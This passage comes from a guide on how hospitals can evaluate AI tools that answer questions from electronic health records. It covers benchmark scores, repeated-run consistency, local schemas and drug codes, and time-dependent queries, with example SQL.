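Other precautions address different problems. Shen and colleagues deleted the patients that the CLINSQL questions were based on, but the tables kept their public names. Wu and colleagues checked whether models had trained on the BRIDGE tasks and found no sign of it for most of them.

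A model can also raise its score by training on similar questions, without training on the test questions themselves. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-Complex*, built a benchmark on the whole of MIMIC-IV with 3,915 test questions and 48,092 training questions. They trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on 6,000 worked solutions to the training questions. Its test score rose from 36% to 55%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 47%. None of the 6,000 came from the test set, so the gain is legitimate. But the training and test questions concern the same database, and Qiao and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't establish any benefit on another one. It is therefore worth asking a vendor whether it trained its model on any MIMIC questions, as well as whether it excluded the test questions.

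### One success or five

The same agent can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Lee and colleagues measured this in EHR-ChatQA by running every task five times. In 286 tasks, the simulated user starts with a vague question and adds conditions one at a time. In the other 80, the user changes the goal partway through, depending on what the agent finds. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, had the highest average score on both sets.

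| o4-mini's result | User adds conditions (286 tasks) | User changes the goal (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five tries | 81.3% | 35.8% |
| Right at least once in five | 96.5% | 66.2% |
| Right all five times | 57.7% | 7.5% |

A vendor could correctly report 96.5%, 81.3% or 57.7% for the same agent on the same tasks. The agent succeeded at least once in five attempts on 96.5% of tasks, and in all five attempts on 57.7%. Papers often label these two measures Pass@5 and Pass^5, which differ by only one character. A doctor who asks a question once and acts on the answer would get the average success rate for a single attempt, which is 81.3%.

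The three figures together also show how the failures are distributed. Suppose that every try at every task had the same 81.3% chance of success, independent of the others. The agent would then get a task right all five times with probability

0.813⁵ ≈ 0.355

and at least once with probability

1 − 0.187⁵ ≈ 0.9998

In fact the agent got 165 of the 286 tasks (57.7%) right every time, far more than 35.5%, and it always failed on 10 (3.5%). The failures therefore cluster on certain tasks. The agent had mixed results on the other 111, getting them right about 61% of the time.

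A hospital can find the 10 tasks that the tool always fails by testing each one once. The 111 tasks that it fails only sometimes are harder to catch. A tester who ran each once would see about 67 succeed, and might well approve the tool for questions that it gets wrong two times in five.

Lee and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user, so they attribute the mixed results to differences in what the user typed. In their example, a user has asked for patients with diabetes and then wants to know how many are over 65. The agent keeps both conditions if the user types "How many of those are over 65?", but if the user asks about their age, "specifically over 65", it may drop the diabetes condition and count every patient in the database over 65. Two doctors would rarely phrase a follow-up the same way, so this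 variation is realistic. Errors in writing the query, often a dropped condition like this one, made up 75% of the inconsistent failures the team examined. Among tasks that failed every time, the most common cause was value mismatch, where the user's word for a drug, test or diagnosis differs from the one in the database.

Requiring a correct answer on every run lowers scores less when the wording stays the same, but it still lowers them. Qiao and colleagues ran 783 of the EHR-Complex questions four times each, with no simulated user and the temperature at zero. The strongest models got about 62% right on a single run and somewhat under 53% right on all four. If the runs had been independent, the models would have answered only about 15% correctly all four times, so the failures are concentrated in the same questions even more than in EHR-ChatQA. The fixed wording probably explains much of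 that difference, but the questions and models also differ between the two studies.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. On the 80 tasks with a changing goal, GPT-4o had a lower average than o4-mini (28.5% against 35.8%), but it got nine tasks (11.2%) right all five times, against six (7.5%) for o4-mini. That difference is too small to recommend GPT-4o, but a hospital that cares most about consistency should still compare products on the all-five figure. It can reasonably expect vendors to supply one, since running all of EHR-ChatQA five times with o4-mini cost about $95.

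### Hard questions and old scores

EHR-Complex, published in June 2026, has some of the most recent scores on a health-record benchmark. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. About 45% of the test questions are about one patient, for example the lowest hematocrit during a second admission. The rest are about groups of patients, for example the average time between two kinds of admission. The overall score combines both types, so it can hide how well a tool handles each one.

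| Model | One patient | Groups of patients | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 41% | 63% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 40% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 17% | 31% |

The relevant figure for GPT-5.4 is 85% for a ward doctor and 45% for an office that counts patients for quality reports. Neither would learn much from the 65%. On questions about single patients, GPT-5.4 did better on laboratory results (91%) than on medications (80%) or vital signs (78%).

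The overall figure also gives six topics equal weight, although the test has 1,505 questions about laboratory results and only 130 about costs and billing, where most models do well. Counting every question equally would lower GPT-5.4's score from 65% to about 62%.

The length of the reference query is a poor guide to how hard a question is, though developers often describe difficulty this way. The average EHR-Complex query has about 32 parts, such as joins, filters and nested queries, compared with 11 for EHRSQL and 3 for MIMICSQL. But within EHR-Complex, models do far better on questions about one patient than on questions about groups, even though the one-patient queries are slightly longer (33.5 parts compared with 30.7).

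Questions about groups of patients are harder because a small misreading applies to every patient and changes the total, while the query still runs and returns a believable number. One question asked how many patients with a particular asthma code had a later admission with both a test for the hormone FSH and a prescription for acetaminophen. The agent included other asthma codes, accepted any drug name containing "acetaminophen", and counted 33 patients instead of the reference answer of 15. Including the other codes was a mistake. A pharmacist might want the wider drug match, but exact-match scoring still counts it as wrong.

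Faulty questions explain little of the benchmark's difficulty. Four model setups, including GPT-5.4 at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on 954 of the 3,915 questions. Reviewers examined 500 of those and judged 475 to be valid.

CLINSQL, from January 2026, consists largely of group questions. One hard question requires the 30-day readmission rate and several other figures for women aged 76 to 86 on Medicare who arrived from another hospital with a heart attack. GPT-5-mini scored 74.7% on CLINSQL, while GPT-5.4, a newer and larger model, scored 45% on the group questions in EHR-Complex. The main reason for the gap is probably that CLINSQL gives partial credit. Buyers should not compare scores from the two benchmarks directly.

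Scores also go out of date quickly. On EHR-Complex, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31%, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 scored 47% and GPT-5.4 scored 65%. A hospital that rejected a product because of a GPT-4o score would be relying on results from a model about half as accurate as GPT-5.4. The best current models would probably score above 65%, since by September 2026 OpenEvidence was comparing its products with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

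A public score may also overstate what a particular product can do. GPT-5.4 scored 65% at high reasoning effort and 58% at low. Low effort is cheaper and faster, so a vendor has good reasons to use it in a product that answers thousands of questions a day. The hospital needs to know which model and setting it is buying, and whether the published score used the same ones.

### Filling in a BenchmarkCard

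*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this checking, called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill in one column once, with facts about how they built the test. Anyone considering a tool then fills in another column, recording whether each fact also holds in their own setting.

The card separates assumptions about the task from assumptions about outcomes. A hospital can test the task assumptions, which concern the questions and conversations, by collecting real ones. Outcomes depend on what people do with the answers, which no benchmark can measure. Raman and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that members of the public asked about their symptoms.

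The card below applies their six questions to EHR-Complex, for a hospital whose ward doctors want to ask about individual patients. The six questions don't cover memorised schemas, repeated runs or the age of the scores, so the last three rows cover those.

| Question | Type | EHR-Complex | Does it hold on the ward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | Testing agents that query a hospital database about one patient or many | Partly. Only the single-patient scores apply. |
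| Who wrote the questions? | Task | Language models wrote query templates from patterns in patient records; software filled in patients and codes | No. Doctors type their own. |
| Do the data contain the answer? | Task | Yes. The team kept only queries that returned a result. | Not always. The first vancomycin dose may appear only in a transfer letter. |
| One exchange or a conversation? | Task | One question. The agent gets up to 50 turns with the database but cannot ask the user anything. | No. Doctors clarify and follow up. |
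| Is the model's output the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No. The doctor decides on the dose. |
| What outcome counts? | Outcome | An exact match with the reference answer | No. What matters is whether the doctor spots the kidney problem in time. |
| Could the model know the schema already? | Task | Yes. The tables have their public MIMIC-IV names. | No. The hospital has its own names. |
| How often did each question run? | Task | Once for the main scores; four times for 783 questions | Partly. Doctors ask once, but in varying words. |
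| Which models, and when? | – | Models up to GPT-5.4, June 2026 | Depends on the product's model and effort setting. |

Raman and colleagues suggest using such cards to find the benchmark closest to the intended use, then choosing a model by its score on that benchmark. For these ward doctors, EHR-ChatQA would match better on conversation and table names, while EHR-Complex has results for newer models and about ten times as many questions. Neither benchmark includes the notes. A hospital might reasonably use EHR-Complex's single-patient scores to shortlist vendors, then ask them for five-run results on EHR-ChatQA.

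A card doesn't show how large each effect is. A "No" can lower a tool's score by 30 points or not at all. FastOMOP's overall score rose by 2.5 points when it moved from MIMIC-IV to the Lancashire hospitals. The hospital has to measure the effects itself. The row on table names is an easy place to start, because a list of tables and columns contains no patient data.

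## Testing against the hospital's own tables, codes and names

Differences in table names are the easiest to fix, because a query for a missing table stops with an error. A query with the right table but the wrong drug name still runs and can return a believable but wrong number.

### One medication question on three databases

Suppose a doctor wants to know how many orders for 75 mg of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, a patient has had. MIMIC-IV splits such an order across three columns. In the copy that Lee and colleagues used for EHR-ChatQA, they contain "clopidogrel", "75.0" and "mg". With the public table names, this query works:

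```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM prescriptions
WHERE subject_id = :patient
  AND drug = 'clopidogrel'
  AND dose_val_rx = '75.0'
  AND dose_unit_rx = 'mg';
```

eICU has the same information in one text string, "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", where "po" means by mouth. The MIMIC-IV query fails there at once, because eICU has no table called `prescriptions`. If a developer corrects only the table and column names, the query runs, compares the whole string with "clopidogrel", finds no match and returns 0. The doctor would conclude that the patient has never had the drug. A correct query has to search inside the string:

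```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM medication AS m
JOIN patient AS p
  ON p.patientunitstayid = m.patientunitstayid
WHERE p.uniquepid = :patient
  AND m.drugname LIKE '%clopidogrel%75 mg%';
```

The query needs the join because eICU links each medication to an intensive care stay, not directly to a patient. It would still miss an order typed as "75mg", without the space, or as Plavix, the drug's best-known trade name.

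A hospital's own database can mix all of these forms. The Korean hospital where Lee and colleagues tested GATE keeps prescriptions in a table called `FT_CRE_MDPR`, with the drug's name in `INGR_MDPR_NM`. The same drug can appear under a trade name, a generic name, a Korean translation, a hospital code or an abbreviation. A query for such a hospital might look like this (the other column names and both codes are invented):

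```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM FT_CRE_MDPR
WHERE PT_NO = :patient
  AND (ORD_CD IN ('CLPD75', 'PLVX75')
       OR (DOSE_MG = 75
           AND (INGR_MDPR_NM ILIKE '%clopidogrel%'
                OR INGR_MDPR_NM ILIKE '%plavix%'
                OR INGR_MDPR_NM LIKE '%클로피도그렐%')));
```

A model can't work out the code `PLVX75` from medical knowledge, so it has to find the code in the data or get it from the pharmacy. The count may still be debatable. If the hospital also stocks a tablet that combines clopidogrel with aspirin, a pharmacist has to decide whether to count those orders.

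### How much larger a hospital schema can be

Benchmark databases are often cut-down versions of the public ones. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a benchmark for catching faulty queries before they run, used versions with 5 to 10 tables, while the full MIMIC-III has 26.

| Database | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, as used in SCARE | 5 | 50 |
| MIMIC-IV, as used in SCARE | 7 | 112 |
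| eICU, as used in SCARE | 10 | 72 |
| MIMIC-IV, as used to test GATE | 17 | about 110 |
| Korean hospital's data warehouse | 29 | about 1,090 |

The two MIMIC-IV rows have almost the same number of columns, and both teams followed the EHRSQL benchmark's version of the data, so the 7 may be a misprint for 17. Other hospitals' schemas could be much smaller or larger than the Korean warehouse's.

The number of columns is the bigger difference. Some of the Korean tables have as many as 73. Lee and colleagues cut off each query result at 8,000 characters before passing it to the model, so a list of all 1,090 columns would have room for about seven characters per name, but `INGR_MDPR_NM`, for example, has 12. An agent therefore can't list every column in one query, and has to pick the tables likely to matter before reading what they contain.

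### Wrong tables and wrong stored values

A hospital may record a drug in one table when a doctor orders it and in another when a nurse gives it. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026), a benchmark of questions about individual patients, found that models often confused the two. One of its questions is how many times a patient took potassium chloride. The correct query counts administrations, but a query that counts prescriptions also returns a number, so a user can't detect the mistake from the result alone.

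A query can also use the right table but the wrong value. In the GATE tests, the word "eosinophil", a type of white blood cell, matched two laboratory measurements at the Korean hospital, "Eosinophil" and "Blood Eosinophil count". The two measurements peaked on different dates, so they led to different evidence about the patient's medications. Both names exist in the database, so a tool that only checks whether a value exists would accept either one.

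Sometimes the stored value is less specific than the answer the doctor wants. When a system at the same hospital was asked for a patient's initial diagnosis, it returned the code M348 and described it as systemic sclerosis with lung involvement. The expected answer was *diffuse* systemic sclerosis with interstitial lung disease. The code doesn't specify the diffuse form, so the system would have needed another source, such as a note, to answer fully.

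EHR-ChatQA gives agents two tools for finding stored values, one that searches for matching text and one that searches for similar meaning. A text search for "clopidogrel" would find the long eICU string, but a text search for "Lopressor" finds nothing in a database that lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate. A model can probably link those two drug names without a search, but it can't do the same for a code that one hospital's pharmacy made up.

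### Local conventions and written definitions

A tool can find the right data and still apply the wrong rule. For example, calculating a patient's hourly urine output requires decisions that can't be made from the column names: how many hours to average over, how to handle gaps between measurements, and whether to subtract fluid that nurses used to flush the bladder.

*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to write such rules down. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was given 28 calculations to reproduce, including severity scores, baseline creatinine and urine output. Of these, 26 used MIMIC-IV and two used eICU. The agent worked once from a short task description and once with a written guide to the clinical rules, item codes, time windows and handling of missing data.

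They scored each column of the agent's output against a reference calculation and averaged the columns:

column score = matching values / (reference rows + extra rows + duplicate rows)

If the reference has 100 rows and the agent gets 90 of them right but adds 20 that shouldn't be there, the column scores 90/120, or 0.75.

On eight of the tasks, the team also tried a shorter document with the clinical rules but no item codes or database-specific instructions. The table shows five of those tasks and the average of all eight, with results from GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5 combined.

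| Calculation | Task description only | Clinical rules added | Full guide added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine output, from raw tables | 0.372 | 0.802 | 0.843 |
| Baseline creatinine, from raw tables | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Suspected infection | 0.720 | 0.932 | 0.820 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.782 |
| Sepsis, from raw tables | 0.356 | 0.400 | 0.391 |
| Average of all eight | 0.606 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

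The rules alone more than doubled the urine output score. They did not change the ventilation score, but the full guide did, probably because the difficulty was in how MIMIC-IV records ventilation rather than in defining it. The sepsis score stayed low throughout. Ill and colleagues chose these eight tasks largely because of the gains they had seen in a pilot, so the averages overstate the usual benefit. Across all 28 tasks, the full guide raised the score from 0.703 to 0.839.

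GPT 5.4 Mini scored 0.802 with the guides, higher than the 0.767 that the stronger GPT 5.5 scored without them. A hospital might therefore gain more by writing down its definitions than by paying for a better model. The guide's content matters too, since the score barely changed when the team supplied a guide to a different task (0.554 compared with 0.553 on ten tasks).

Despite the average score of 0.839, only 25 of 280 runs with a guide passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without one. On ten tasks, agents given the SQL behind the reference calculation passed every check in 49 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 100 for agents with the written guide, even though their average scores were almost identical (0.837 and 0.833).

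That comparison favors the SQL, because the SQL produced the answers. But a hospital can have the same advantage if its analysts already have a trusted query for urine output. They should give the tool that query along with the definition.

M4Bench measures whether a tool's answers match those of public research code, which clinicians may disagree with. When the code calculates SOFA, a score of organ failure, it counts a missing component as zero, the value for a healthy organ. A hospital that treats missing results as unknown would get different scores for the same patients, and a tool that followed the public code would be wrong there.

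### Arithmetic after a correct lookup

A language model can also receive the right rows and still miscount them. *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pasting tables into the prompt, so the models had nothing to look up. The tables came from 50,000 emergency visits in 2024 to the seven hospitals of Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and each had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. Nine models had to count the rows that met one condition, or several conditions with exclusions.

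On the questions with several conditions, GPT-4o got 49.4% right when it answered directly and 77.4% when it reasoned step by step. Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 85.8% with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to under 60% on the largest, mainly because of the additional rows. Extra columns made little difference. Even the largest of these tables is far smaller than the set of laboratory results from a typical hospital stay.

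The errors almost disappeared for GPT-4o and the Qwen 2.5 models when they wrote Python code to do the counting, though each model had only 50 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, the best at reasoning through the tables, returned 98% of its code in a format that the test software couldn't read.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on 25 rows, but a vendor may still use a small, cheap model for routine questions. Text-to-SQL tools mostly avoid the problem because the database does the counting. Buyers of a RAG or full-context tool should ask whether it runs code for sums, counts and averages or leaves them to the language model.

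### Mapping the records to OMOP

Before a hospital can copy its records into the OMOP layout, someone has to decide which OMOP column each local column belongs in. *SCHEMORA* (Gungor, Paulsen and Kang, 2025) cites estimates that mapping a single dataset takes 40 to 80 hours of expert work.

Language models can do some of that work. On a test of mapping MIMIC-III to OMOP, the best published system, Matchmaker, chose the right column 62.2% of the time. *ConStruM* (Chen, Zhang and Jagadish, 2026) rebuilt Matchmaker with GPT-4.1 and got 95 of 155 columns right (61.3%). Giving the model extra information about the surrounding tables raised the total to 96. The same kind of information had raised accuracy from about 52% to 95% on two surveys full of near-identical questions, so a lack of context is probably not the main obstacle on MIMIC-III. Newer models may do better.

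Gungor and colleagues' own system ranked the right column first 54.3% of the time and in its top five 80.4% of the time. A data manager could work from those shortlists, but for about one column in five, the shortlist would not include the right match.

The accuracy figures also give harmless and harmful mistakes equal weight. SCHEMORA matched several admission numbers to the right column name in the wrong OMOP table. Both columns identify the same hospital visit, so some queries would still work. SCHEMORA also matched the time of a transfer between services to the end of a stay instead of the start. With that error, every answer about when a patient moved could be wrong.

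A hospital that has matched its columns to a shared layout still has to link every local drug and test code to a standard one, such as `PLVX75` to the standard code for clopidogrel. Accuracy can also vary under a shared layout, as FastOMOP's drop on single-drug questions in Lancashire showed.

### Reading the records through FHIR

A tool that reads records through FHIR doesn't need the hospital's table names, but it must know which resources to combine and how they refer to one another. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions about records in this format. The agents struggled both to retrieve the right data and to reason about it.

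Frew and colleagues tested two approaches on the FHIR version of MIMIC-IV. A model either read the relevant resources itself or wrote a query in FHIRPath, a language for picking values out of FHIR data. With OpenAI's o4-mini, reading took about 630,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with about 1,600 for writing a query. Reading also failed on 36% of the clinician-worded questions, mostly because the record was too long. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and none got more than 42% right with either approach.

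Training on examples raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 27% to 79% on new wordings of question types it had trained on. But training lowered accuracy on questions that needed two resource types missing from the examples, locations and medication administrations. A hospital should therefore check that the vendor's training examples covered every resource type its staff will ask about.

Frew and colleagues argue that a model trained this way would work on any system that meets the US data standard, but one of their own queries gives good reason to doubt this. The query checks whether a patient's latest blood serology test found any organisms, which it recognises by MIMIC's own codes. At a hospital with different codes, the query would run normally and return "false" even if the laboratory had found an organism.

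### How GATE tests its guesses

Most text-to-SQL agents write a complete query, run it and then try to repair it. If the query for clopidogrel returns 0, the agent may simply accept the answer. GATE delays the uncertain part until it has looked at the data. For the clopidogrel question, it would work roughly like this:

1. It writes the part it is sure of, such as this patient's rows in `FT_CRE_MDPR`, and leaves the drug condition blank.
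2. It lists possible ways to fill the blank, along with the result that would support each one. The drug might appear as "clopidogrel", as "Plavix" or as a code.
3. It runs a small query on the part it is sure of, for example to list the drug names in those rows.
4. It compares the result with its guesses, fills in the blank and saves what it learned. If no guess fits, it runs another query or changes the plan.
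5. It repeats this until the query has no blanks, and a language model picks the final answer from several finished candidates.

GATE's lead over simpler methods comes partly from making more calls to the language model. It averaged 36 calls per question, compared with 6 for the simple agent ReAct. When Lee and colleagues ran ReAct six times and had a model choose the best answer, ReAct came within about two questions of GATE on the hospital's set of 47. GATE lost the most accuracy when they removed the step that identifies which blank is blocking the query. Removing the reuse of saved findings lowered its score by only about one question.

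The saved findings could themselves be useful. GATE stored 912 of them while answering the 47 questions, and a manual check found only five that were wrong. The study reused findings only between competing plans for the same question, so it is unclear how well they would work for new questions. A hospital could still have a pharmacist and an analyst review them and keep the correct ones.

GATE can learn only conventions that appear in the data. It can't find out from a query whether the pharmacy wants combination tablets included in the count. When a patient has never taken clopidogrel, the tool also has to look at other patients' orders to learn how the hospital records the drug, which it can't do if it can open only one chart at a time.

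### A test procedure

The vendor can do the first part without any patient data from the hospital:

1. **Rename a public database.** The hospital sends its list of tables and columns, and the vendor uses those names, instead of EHR-ChatQA's, for the renaming check on MIMIC-IV. If the hospital keeps drug, dose and unit in one string, the vendor merges those columns as well.

M4Bench gives an idea of how far a tool's score might fall on a hospital's own database. With the written guides, GPT 5.4 Mini scored 0.794 on the original MIMIC-IV schema, 0.696 after the team disguised the names and 0.668 after they rearranged the tables. A much larger drop in the hospital's own test would be a warning sign.

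The remaining steps use the hospital's own database:

2. **List the local synonyms.** Pharmacists and laboratory staff write down every name and code for the drugs and tests that doctors ask about most, including codes no longer in use. They should also list lookalikes that the tool must keep separate.

| Term | Also appears as | Keep separate from |
|---|---|---|
| Clopidogrel | Clopidogrel bisulfate, Plavix, local codes | Tablets combined with aspirin, if the pharmacy counts them separately |
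| Metoprolol tartrate | Lopressor, local codes | Metoprolol succinate, the slow-release form |
| White blood cell count | WBC, local codes | White cells in urine or spinal fluid |

3. **Ask each question under every name.** The answers should agree. If "Plavix" returns two orders and "clopidogrel" returns five, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester knows this without having a reference answer. Matching answers can still both be wrong, for example if neither search includes `PLVX75`, so an analyst should check some of them by hand.
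4. **Test with and without written definitions.** For each calculated measure, the definition should give the units, the time window, the treatment of missing values and what one row of the result represents. It should also include the hospital's own query if there is one.
5. **Find the cause of each wrong answer.** The tester needs the tool's queries and the rows they returned, so the hospital should make sure before buying that the vendor will provide both.

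| Cause | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | Compare the query's tables with the ones an analyst would use | Add table descriptions, or hide tables the tool doesn't need |
| Wrong stored value | Search the database for each value in the query and its synonyms | Add the missing names and codes to the tool's list |
| Wrong convention | Work out one patient's result by hand from the written definition | Give the tool the definition or the hospital's query |
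| Wrong arithmetic | Give the tool the correct rows and ask only for the calculation | Have the database or a program do the calculation |

The tester should check for these causes in the order shown, because a query on the wrong table makes the later checks meaningless. The tester should also rerun the question after every fix, because a query that missed the Plavix orders may also be counting cancelled orders.

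## Testing questions that depend on time

A query can use the right table, drug name and definition and still return the wrong rows because it covers the wrong period. For example, the vancomycin query left out the baseline creatinine and could start from a dose given three years earlier.

Many of the questions hospital staff ask involve time. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled 222 staff at a Korean university hospital and built a public benchmark, *EHRSQL*, from the replies. In EHRSQL, 93.2% of the reference queries use at least one time column, compared with 26.6% in the older MIMICSQL. The team systematically added time expressions to its question templates, so the 93.2% overstates how often staff mention time.

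### Kinds of time question

| Kind | Example | What the tool has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Date | What was the creatinine on March 3? | Which of that day's results to report |
| Window | Any creatinine above 1.5 in the last 48 hours? | The current time, and whether to count hours or calendar days |
| First or last | When was the first vancomycin dose? | Whether to search this admission or the whole record |
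| Order of events | Did creatinine rise before vancomycin started? | Times from two tables, one of which may give only a date |
| Trend | Is creatinine rising? | Every value in the period, in order and in the same unit |
| Duration | How long has the patient been on vancomycin? | Pauses, and treatment that hasn't ended |
| Before or after treatment | What was the creatinine before the first dose? | The time of the dose, then the closest earlier result, perhaps from another admission |

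The same term can mean different things for different data. EHRSQL defines the "last hospital visit" as the latest one with a discharge time, which excludes the current stay, but a doctor who asks for the last creatinine wants the current stay included. For length of stay, EHRSQL has separate templates for discharged patients (discharge minus admission) and current ones (now minus admission). A tool that uses only the first formula can't calculate length of stay for current patients, because they have no discharge time.

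Time windows also need a defined starting point. One CLINSQL question by Shen and colleagues is about diagnostic procedures in the first 72 hours of a patient's first intensive care stay. If the patient spent two days on a ward first, a tool that counts from hospital admission will include procedures from those two days and miss those from the last two days of the correct window.

### What public data does to time

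Johnson and colleagues shifted the dates in MIMIC-IV in a way that preserves the intervals within each patient's record but not those between patients. Two patients with the same admission date in the database were probably never in the hospital together, so researchers can't use the data to test questions such as which patients were on the ward when an outbreak began. The database gives the true year only as a three-year range. For example, a patient whose shifted admission year is 2150 might have been admitted between 2011 and 2013.

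This also affects the vancomycin query, because the Boston hospital introduced its barcode system for recording doses between 2014 and 2016. The query will find no doses for most earlier patients, even those who received the drug, and users can't tell from these patients' shifted dates that dose records may be missing.

De-identification blanked out the dates in the notes, so a discharge summary may mention a rise in creatinine without a date that a tool could match to the laboratory table. A hospital's own notes include dates, some of which will be wrong.

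The shifted dates are also in the future. If a tool takes the time from the computer's clock and looks for results dated after 48 hours ago, it will get the patient's entire record, because 2150 is later than 2026. Anyone testing on MIMIC therefore has to give the tool an artificial current time.

EHRSQL's "now" is 23:59 on December 31, 2105. The team moved all admissions into the years 2100 to 2105, deleted everything after that minute, and treated patients with no discharge time as still in the hospital. This makes it possible to ask about "yesterday" or "this month", but the choice of minute makes some mistakes invisible:

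| Wording | Period starts, with EHRSQL's clock | Period starts, on a ward at 08:00 on March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | December 31, 00:00 | March 5, 00:00 |
| Since one day ago | December 30, 23:59 | March 4, 08:00 |
| This year | January 1, 2105, 00:00 | January 1, 00:00 |
| Since one year ago | December 31, 2104, 23:59 | March 5 of last year, 08:00 |

Questions in EHRSQL treat the current time as 23:59 on 31 December, so "today" and "since one day ago" cover periods that differ by only one minute, as do "this year" and "since one year ago". A tool that confuses the phrases in either pair will still get the right answer almost every time. On a ward at 08:00, a tool that confuses "today" with "since one day ago" would add 16 hours of results that the doctor didn't ask for, or leave out 16 hours that the doctor did.

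Shifted dates can also make a public test harder than answering questions in a hospital. Lee and colleagues, who built GATE, list shifted dates and time formats among EHRSQL's difficulties. A hospital will have its own time formats, but its dates won't be shifted.

Public tests often cover short periods. The average hospital stay in MIMIC-IV is 4.5 days, or 11.0 for patients who needed intensive care. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) found that the records in MIMIC-Instr, a set of questions and answers that a model wrote from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, cover 7.2 days on average. *ESL-Bench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of EHRSQL.

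Cui and colleagues blame the MIMIC data, which they describe as having no long timelines beyond intensive care. That goes too far for MIMIC-IV, which includes some patients with dozens of admissions. But the average is only 2.4 admissions per patient, so researchers have to select those patients deliberately.

A benchmark with long patient records may still contain few questions about the distant past. The records in MedAlign, a clinician-written benchmark, cover 10.7 years on average, but 55.3% of its instructions concern the last quarter of the patient's timeline and 29.5% concern the last twentieth. This partly reflects what doctors need to know, but it makes MedAlign a poor test for a clinic that often has to find out why a patient stopped a drug six years ago.

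### When something happened and when staff could see it

Most entries in a record have at least two times, and some have three. A radiographer takes an X-ray at 07:00, a radiologist dictates the report at 08:30, and ward staff can read it once the radiologist signs it at 11:00. A tool needs the earliest time to answer questions about the order of events and the latest to answer questions about what the doctor could have known.

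Suppose a patient's creatinine was 1.0 on Monday. On Tuesday a nurse takes blood at 06:00, and the laboratory reports a creatinine of 1.9 at 09:00. On Wednesday the laboratory finds a fault in its machine and corrects the result to 1.1. At 08:00 on Tuesday, and again at 10:00, a doctor asks for the latest creatinine.

At 08:00 the right answer is 1.0, from Monday, ideally with a remark that a newer sample is in the laboratory. At 10:00 it is 1.9, even though that value later turned out to be wrong. Whether a test reproduces those answers depends on how its database stores the result:

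| What the test database keeps | Answer at 08:00 | Answer at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected value, with the time of the sample | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Corrected value, with the time of the first report | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Corrected value, with the time of the correction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every version, each with its own report time | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Only the last database gives the right answer both times. If graders used any of the others as the reference, they would mark a tool wrong at 10:00 for reporting what was in the chart. The difference also matters for treatment, because a jump from 1.0 to 1.9 is a good reason to reconsider the vancomycin dose, while a change to 1.1 probably isn't.

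MIMIC-IV has two time columns for laboratory results. `charttime` is when staff took the sample, and `storetime` is when the result became available. A query for the latest result at a given moment needs both:

```sql
SELECT l.charttime, l.valuenum
FROM labevents AS l
JOIN d_labitems AS d ON d.itemid = l.itemid
WHERE l.subject_id = :patient
  AND d.label = 'Creatinine' AND d.fluid = 'Blood'
  AND l.storetime < :question_time
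ORDER BY l.charttime DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query filters by `storetime` to exclude results that nobody had yet, and sorts by `charttime` because a laboratory can finish a later sample before an earlier one. At 08:00, the query doesn't return the 06:00 sample at all, so a tool could learn that the result is pending only by checking another source, such as the list of orders.

MIMIC-III has no `storetime` for laboratory results, so a benchmark built on it can't apply this filter to them. Even in MIMIC-IV, the filter can't recover values that the hospital overwrote, such as the interim culture results that the database leaves out.

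### The ClinSeekAgent time rule

*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a whole record. Its agent searches MIMIC-IV data to predict, for example, a patient's next diagnosis or whether the patient will die in the hospital. Before each question, the team builds a separate copy of the record that contains only what was available at that moment. All the agent's tools, including its SQL queries, run on that copy, so even a query without a time filter can't return later data.

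The main parts of the rule are:

- A laboratory result appears at its `storetime`, not when staff took the sample.
- A note appears once its author has stored it, and a radiology report once it is final. The X-ray itself can appear earlier.
- Diagnosis and procedure codes appear 24 hours after discharge, because staff assign them when the stay is over and MIMIC-IV doesn't give the time.
- Details that staff fill in later stay hidden even when the rest of the row is visible. An admission row, for example, also holds the discharge time and whether the patient died.
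- The total amount and duration of a treatment stay hidden until the treatment ends.

Wu and colleagues compared the rule with the settings of two earlier benchmarks, AgentEHR-Bench and EHR-Bench, which select records by the time of the event. They found that under these settings, the input for some questions contained the answer. One question asked the model to predict a patient's diagnosis at 17:47. The original setting included the discharge summary because its `charttime` was midnight that morning, although the summary wasn't stored until 18:19. The summary gave the diagnosis as a flare of Crohn's disease, a bowel condition.

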